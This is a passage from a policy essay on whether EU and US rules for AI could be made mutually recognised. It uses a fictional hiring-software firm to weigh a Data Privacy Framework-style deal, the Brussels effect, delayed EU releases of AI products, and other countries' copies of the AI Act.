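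Officials on both sides say the framework is sound. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce the law and most complaints should be resolved before they reach it. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall broadly agrees but describes its assessment as ongoing. Greenstein is probably right about everyday complaints. The harder case is when the president does not want the FTC to pursue a particular company, because a commissioner who pursues it anyway can now lose her job.

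### What an AI version might look like

In 2000 the American legal scholar Gregory Shaffer argued that the EU's power to block data transfers was pushing American companies towards stronger privacy protection. He later examined Safe Harbor alongside mutual recognition agreements in *Managing US-EU Trade Relations Through Mutual Recognition and Safe Harbor Agreements* (2002).

Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, note that no world agency enforces common rules, so the importing country must either do all the checking itself or rely on the exporting country's authorities. They add that such recognition is always conditional and that a government can grant it unilaterally. The Data Privacy Framework fits this description because the European Commission approved its principles and American authorities enforce them.

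An AI version could copy its main parts.

| | Data Privacy Framework | Possible version for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | To follow a set of privacy principles | To use suitable data, test for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight |
| Where it registers | With the Department of Commerce, every year | With the same department, listing each AI system |
| Who handles complaints | The company, then an independent body or arbitrators | The same, with access to the system's test results |
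| Who enforces the promises | Mainly the FTC | The FTC or a new agency |
| What the EU does in return | Lets data flow to the company | Lets the company sell without following the AI Act's own procedure |

Under this scheme, Rankwell would certify its hiring tool in Washington and start selling it in Munich. If it had lied about its bias tests, the FTC could sue it for deception.

### Why the model fits AI badly

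The Commission could not set this up alone, because the AI Act has no counterpart to Article 45 of the GDPR. Article 39 of the AI Act lets approved foreign bodies assess products against EU rules, but it does not exempt any company from those rules. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the act.

They would also give up more than the EU gave up for data. The Data Privacy Framework settles only whether data may go to the United States. It does not replace the GDPR, which still binds Rankwell's customers in Munich and can apply directly to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. The AI Act's duties, by contrast, come from selling or using a system in Europe. An arrangement that let Rankwell skip them would replace European law with American supervision in the EU's own market.

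Another difference is that privacy principles can apply to everything a company does with personal data, while the AI Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system. A certificate for the whole company would not show whether a particular tool is fair, which is also a weakness of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Washington would need evidence on each tool and a new certification after each major change. Such a certification would closely resemble the declaration of conformity Rankwell already has to sign.

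If Rankwell's authorised representative in the EU charged €5,000 a year, and the American scheme made the representative unnecessary but charged €2,000, Rankwell would save €3,000 a year. It would still have to find European data, test for bias and run a quality management system. These duties would cost far more, and the scheme could save Rankwell much more only by dropping some of them. European competitors would then object, and the Commission could hardly call the protection equivalent.

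The arrangement would be riskier for AI companies, too. When the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, it gave companies no transition period, but they could fall back on standard contractual clauses. If the court annulled an AI arrangement, Rankwell would have to comply with the full AI Act. Unless it had already prepared the European paperwork, it might have to stop selling in the EU for months.

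### Who would enforce the promises?

Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that when an exporting country's authorities check compliance with foreign rules, they have to learn those rules. The FTC would have to understand European law on discrimination and accept its aims. At present it seems poorly suited to that role. It objected that Colorado had not narrowed its AI law enough, although the new law requires far less of companies than the AI Act does. Trump's executive order of December 2025 also directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. If Rankwell set its tool to ignore gaps in employment so that it would treat mothers more fairly, the FTC might regard the original ranking as truthful and object to the correction the EU wanted.

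The FTC also has no authority over banks, so a bank that developed its own credit-scoring system could not join a scheme that depended on the FTC alone.

The FTC's record on enforcing transatlantic privacy promises is thin. It brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the arrangement began. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024), part of its first review of the Data Privacy Framework, says the FTC looks for violations in every privacy investigation. But the FTC had received no referrals from other authorities and only a few complaints. Two concerned companies listed as inactive members, two concerned companies that were not taking part, and one did not involve data from the EU.

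The small number of complaints could mean that companies keep their promises, or that Europeans do not know where to complain. The second explanation would be a serious worry for hiring software, because victims rarely see the harm. An agency would have to inspect systems on its own initiative.

Some of the problems with data transfers would matter less for AI. Access by American intelligence agencies, which brought down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, has little to do with whether a hiring tool is fair. The treaty rule that noyb cites concerns authorities that supervise personal data, so the EU might accept a less independent authority for AI. But the Supreme Court's ruling affects how companies are supervised, which is the part of the data framework that an AI version would copy.

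### What could still be useful

An adequacy decision for AI does not yet seem to have a prominent advocate. A chapter published by IRPP, a Canadian think tank, proposes wider use of regulatory equivalence to reduce trade costs, but not for AI in particular. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (2026) in September that the EU and the United States often end up addressing very similar concerns, though the United States does so more through court cases. This could support recognition of some American rules, although similar concerns do not guarantee similar protection.

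In a more modest version, an American office could handle paperwork for small exporters in place of a private representative in the EU. It would keep their technical files, check that these were complete and answer questions from European authorities, who would still decide whether a system complied. The EU would have to change its rule on representatives, but not its requirements for the systems.

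Some public promises could also be enforced without a new agreement. If an American developer signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and falsely told American customers that it followed the code, the FTC could probably treat this as deception. The Commission would keep its own powers, so Europeans would not depend on the FTC to act.

The EU could most plausibly accept American rules as equivalent for the most advanced models, because California's law already overlaps with the code. The Commission could, for instance, accept Californian incident reports that met the European deadline and contained the same information. It would have more reason to go further if Congress passed a federal law enforced by a capable regulator. The bills under discussion concentrate on the most advanced models, so they would do little for Rankwell.

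## Will companies keep one product for both markets or split them?

A company can build its product to the stricter set of rules and sell that version everywhere, without waiting for governments to recognise each other's rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after finding that companies applied EU rules worldwide when one version was cheaper than two. The record for AI is mixed so far. The leading chatbot models now usually come out in Europe and the United States at the same time, but Apple and others have held back European releases of features built on such models, mostly blaming laws other than the AI Act.

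### When one version is cheaper

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

- The market is so large that companies do not want to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can take their money to another country.
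- Making separate versions is impossible or costs more than making one.

Phone chargers met all five conditions. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple changed its iPhones worldwide more than a year earlier instead of building two kinds. Beef failed the last condition because American ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and still profit from using hormones on the rest.

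A company can switch off a software feature in one country, but more fundamental changes are harder to confine to one market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use the term "early forking" for a fundamental change early in development, after which the developer may have to maintain two systems in parallel. Rankwell, the fictional maker of hiring software, could easily add a warning message for European recruiters only. If it had to retrain its model for Europe so that gaps in employment counted for less, it would have two models to test and update.

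Suppose a second version costs Rankwell €150,000 a year to maintain, and the European features cost €100 a year for each customer who has them. With 1,000 American customers, giving everyone the European version adds €100,000 a year, so Rankwell keeps one product. With 5,000, it adds €500,000, so Rankwell maintains two versions. The work it has already done for Europe doesn't affect the choice, because Rankwell pays for that either way.

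In this example, a bigger home market makes splitting more attractive. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the opposite, that large American technology companies would be particularly likely to keep one product for both markets. They could still be right if a second version costs a large company far more, for instance because dozens of its other products depend on the same model.

### A forecast from 2022

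Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They thought companies selling abroad would probably offer EU-compliant versions of medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric systems. They considered this less likely for credit scoring and government software, because those markets are more regional.

They also thought the requirements for risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. Their list does not include data or human oversight. The omission of data, at least, fits Rankwell's position, since German job applications would do little to improve its rankings in Ohio.

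Nobody can test the main part of the forecast until the high-risk rules apply, but a few of its side predictions can already be checked against events. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter AI legislation than the EU. That still holds for hiring software, though Washington showed that it can also decide what Europeans may use when it ordered foreign users of two Anthropic models cut off in June 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung also guessed, judging by what separate versions would cost, that much of the EU's Digital Markets Act would not spread abroad. Apple has since provided good evidence for this.

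Other forecasters disagreed about how much the AI Act would influence companies' practices outside the EU. Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the act even in the United States. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected only a limited Brussels effect. The large companies have stayed, but that alone does not show what they offer their American customers.

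### What companies held back

A commentary in Fortune (January 2025) listed products from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple that Europeans had received late or not at all. The table shows some of the best-known cases since 2024.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Law the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini phone app | February 2024 | June 2024 | No single law |
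| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, at first for text only | Data protection law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | April 2025 on iPhones | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No single law |
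| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI | 2026 | On Macs in 2026, on iPhones not before 2027 | Digital Markets Act |

Most of these products reached Europe within a year of their American launch, but Meta's assistant took 18 months. Meta had paused the European launch in June 2024, after the Irish privacy authority asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. The version Europeans eventually got had not been trained on their posts, so for a time Meta ran a different product in Europe.

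Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies delay or withhold models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. For Meta alone, the EU figure was about 26%. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked the most capable model, reached the EU 71 days late in 2024, but European developers could build on the model from the first day.

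Delays have become rarer. GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 among models released to the general public. GovAI suggests that companies have become better at complying, and that regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to these models.

The study counts models, not the features built on them, so it would miss a case like Siri AI. It also gives minor and major models equal weight. A 71-day delay to the best model available may have been worse for European users than the permanent absence of a dozen obscure ones.

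### Which law was to blame?

GovAI attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. The 68 cases seem to combine the EU and Britain, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. The attributions are tentative because they rely on public sources, and a late company may prefer to blame a regulator.

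Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more trouble than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, adds that in July the EU was considering changes to its data rules that would make them easier for AI developers to work with. If the changes pass, the largest known cause of delay may shrink just as the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

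Apple's complaint is about a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which obliges it to let rival products work with the iPhone as well as its own do. Apple launched Apple Intelligence late in Europe, and in June 2026 it held back its redesigned assistant, Siri AI, there without giving a release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

Apple (2026) argues that giving other companies' assistants the same deep access would expose users to serious risks. It offered to build Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between those assistants and the phone, and to introduce it gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) describes the offer as an EU-specific solution, so Apple was willing to split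 the product, but not on the terms the Commission wanted. The Commission blames Apple for the delay, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

Siri AI already answers in French on Macs sold in Europe (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI*), but the iPhone has to wait. The AI Act and the privacy rules cannot easily explain the difference, because they apply to both devices. The Digital Markets Act is a likelier explanation, because its relevant duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's.

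The same comparison weakens Apple's security argument. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple launched Siri AI on Macs even though they are fairly open to other companies' software, which brings risks. Apple could reply that people carry their phones everywhere and keep more private information on them.

Some observers doubt that law was the real reason. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the law a pretext and suggests that the assistant was unfinished and still lacked many languages. Aymeric cites a Bloomberg report that Apple knowingly used the assistant's absence from the EU to put pressure on Brussels. These explanations could all be partly true. mobiFlip reported that the outlook for a European launch had become "optimistic" by early November, although Bloomberg had expected no launch on iPhones before 2027.

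None of the cases in the table is a good precedent for high-risk AI. The AI Act does not require Rankwell to open its product to competitors, and Rankwell could not remove the high-risk features from an EU version, because ranking applicants is all the product does. It would have to comply with the Act or stay out of the EU market.

### Do companies follow the AI Act outside Europe?

Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their public documents are headquartered outside the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which produced the figure, sees it as evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one. The data come from 2,973 companies in a database described in *Responsible AI in Practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026).

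The 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Only 13% of the companies, about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53%, about 205, cited the act, and 47% of that group were outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of the foreign group, so the finding that the United States leads the field rests on about 34 companies.

Hajdari also writes that these companies have no legal duty to follow the act. Many probably do have one, because the act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing a law's legal reach abroad with voluntary adoption. An American company that complies for its customers in Munich is only obeying the law. For a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, it would have to follow the act for its customers in Ohio too.

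A mention in a company document is weak evidence of that. Only 12.4% of companies in the database require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it.

Documents spread more easily between markets than product changes. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which Americans can also read once it is online. But compliance with this requirement is incomplete even in the EU. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that about a third of the summaries it looked for did not exist when enforcement began in August 2026. Others were hard to find; OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act.

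### A legal argument that assumes the answer

In the University of Vienna master's thesis *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Katharina Gmeiner (2026) largely takes the Brussels effect for granted. Gmeiner argues that American companies will apply the AI Act worldwide because one compliant product is considerably cheaper than two. Americans would then live under restrictions on AI-generated speech that Congress probably could not impose, since the First Amendment sharply limits government regulation of speech. Courts could not help them, because the amendment binds the government, not companies acting by choice. Gmeiner concludes that Congress will end up under pressure.

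The constitutional part of the argument is careful and does not depend on how many companies behave this way, but the economic part does. Her legal analysis can show what would follow if companies extended EU rules to Americans, but not that they do. She points to companies' early support for the EU's code of practice, but that support concerns how they satisfy the Commission and is weak evidence of how they treat their American products. Gmeiner is right that the effect can occur even when a company is technically able to make two versions. Whether it does then depends on the cost of a second version, which varies by product. Apple's choices show that a very large company may offer less in Europe rather than change its products worldwide.

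The thesis also depends on firms being able to comply with both sets of rules at once, and American officials have made this harder. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government could count as an unfair or deceptive practice under US law. His letters were about online speech and encryption, and keeping better records of an AI system is unlikely to draw the same objection. But a company that changed its chatbot's answers for all users to satisfy EU regulators would take a legal risk at home that splitting the product would avoid.

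### Which governments copied the AI Act?

Governments can also spread EU rules by copying them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* calls this the *de jure* Brussels effect, as opposed to the *de facto* one, in which companies adopt EU standards themselves. Copying affects trade because a company can reuse the work it did for the EU market wherever the local law resembles the EU's.

| Country | Status | What resembles the AI Act | What it leaves out |
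|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, labels on AI-generated content, a local representative for large foreign companies | Banned practices, compulsory certification, large fines |
| Japan | Mostly in force since June 2025 | Very little beyond general principles | A high-risk category, proof before sale, fines |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024, and the lower house was still considering it a year later | Banned practices, high-risk uses, impact assessments, substantial fines | CE marking and the rest of the EU's product-safety procedure |
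| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk categories and conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Much of the detail, which the government sets by decree |

South Korea's law is the most useful comparison, and it takes ideas from both sides. Rankwell would have to manage risks, explain its rankings, provide for human oversight and keep records there, so it could adapt much of its European file. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about €18,000, and for the most powerful models South Korea chose California's threshold of 10^26 operations instead of the EU's lower one.

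Japan's AI Promotion Act, by contrast, supports research and lets the government issue guidelines and investigate problems. Most of the act took effect on 4 June 2025, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). Companies have to cooperate, but the act provides no fines if they do not.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that the AI Act has inspired few imitators. It names Peru as the exception, with two AI laws modeled on the EU's, but quotes analysts who doubt that Peru has the means to enforce them. It found similar bills only in Canada and Brazil, and the Canadian one lapsed in January 2025. Vietnam's law suggests that the paper slightly understates the act's influence, but no large economy has copied the whole act, and Colorado tried part of it and retreated. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that other countries would adopt parts of the EU's rules, which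 is roughly what has happened.

### What does it cost when rules differ?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much trade in AI is lost because countries regulate AI differently. The available figures measure related quantities.

FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies, in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. Sixty per cent said they got access to the most advanced models late. This is far higher than GovAI's 11%, possibly because one late model can affect every developer waiting for it. Companies that resent regulation may also have been more likely to answer the survey, and "delayed" could mean a week or a year.

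In 2025, the OECD and the WTO estimated that if every country fully restricted data flows across its borders, world output would fall by about 4.5% and exports by about 8.5%. This is an extreme case, and it concerns data rather than AI rules. In the same model, removing all data regulation also did harm, because people trusted foreign services less. Open flows with safeguards gave the best result. An estimate for AI would also have to include the trust that regulation creates, since some European employers may buy a foreign hiring tool only because the AI Act obliges its maker to test it.

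Such an estimate will be difficult for years. Trade statistics do not separate AI from other software, and the high-risk rules will produce no data before 2028. GovAI could count late models because four famous companies had announced them in the United States, but if Rankwell quietly decides not to sell its product in Europe, that decision will not appear in any dataset.

### Small exporters and small countries

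That silent decision is probably the most common response among small companies. With 100 customers, Rankwell would have to spend €150,000 a year, or €1,500 per customer, on a second version, which would be absurd. It would either sell one European-standard product to everyone or not sell in Europe. A company that plans to export from the start might choose the single product because it can collect the right data and keep the right records as it builds, whereas one that has sold in America for ten years would have to redo old work.

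Governments of smaller economies face a similar choice. A country that copies the AI Act spares its exporters some duplication if they sell mainly to Europe, but it needs an authority that can judge whether an AI system is fair. Peru's experience suggests that setting up such an authority is harder than passing the law. A country that follows the permissive American approach avoids that expense, but its exporters first face European requirements when they try to sell in Europe. The United States has also used tariff deals to get American standards accepted abroad.

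In a resolution, the European Parliament says it wants the AI Act to become an international benchmark, with minimum worldwide protection against the most serious risks and stricter rules among like-minded partners. It also warns that poorer countries could become dependent on imported models. A strict law could increase that dependence if only large foreign companies could afford to comply.

Singapore has tried to avoid choosing. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found five trade agreements with clauses specifically about AI, and Singapore is a party to four of them. Its agreement with Britain encourages the two countries to make their AI frameworks work together. But the five agreements' AI clauses are only 150 to 350 words long, do not define AI and contain soft commitments. None would excuse a Singaporean company from meeting a European requirement. They mostly keep officials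 talking, which may be useful to a small country that cannot set the rules itself.

### Can different rules be useful experiments?

If nobody knows the best way to regulate AI, a single rule could spread a mistake worldwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as laboratories testing different approaches to AI law. Political scientists use the term "experimentalism" for a deliberate version of this, in which governments agree on broad goals, try different methods, compare the results and revise their rules.

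GovAI's figures allow a comparison of similar laws under different regulators, because Britain kept the EU's data protection law in broadly the same form after it left. Companies delayed or withheld a smaller share of models in Britain than in the EU, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If that is right, the EU could reduce delays by telling companies sooner what the law requires, without weakening it.

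Hiring software could provide another natural experiment. By 2029 the EU will have required proof before sale for more than a year, Colorado will have required notices and explanations, and most American states will have required neither. Researchers could compare how often similar applicants reach the shortlist under each system, but only if employers or vendors release their figures and governments measure bias in the same way. Otherwise, exporters will have paid to comply with different rules without producing evidence of how those rules affect hiring.

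Regulatory experiments also make sense only where a failure stays small and local. A poor rule on hiring tools hurts applicants in one place until legislators fix it. But if a lightly regulated model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere, including in countries that chose stricter rules.
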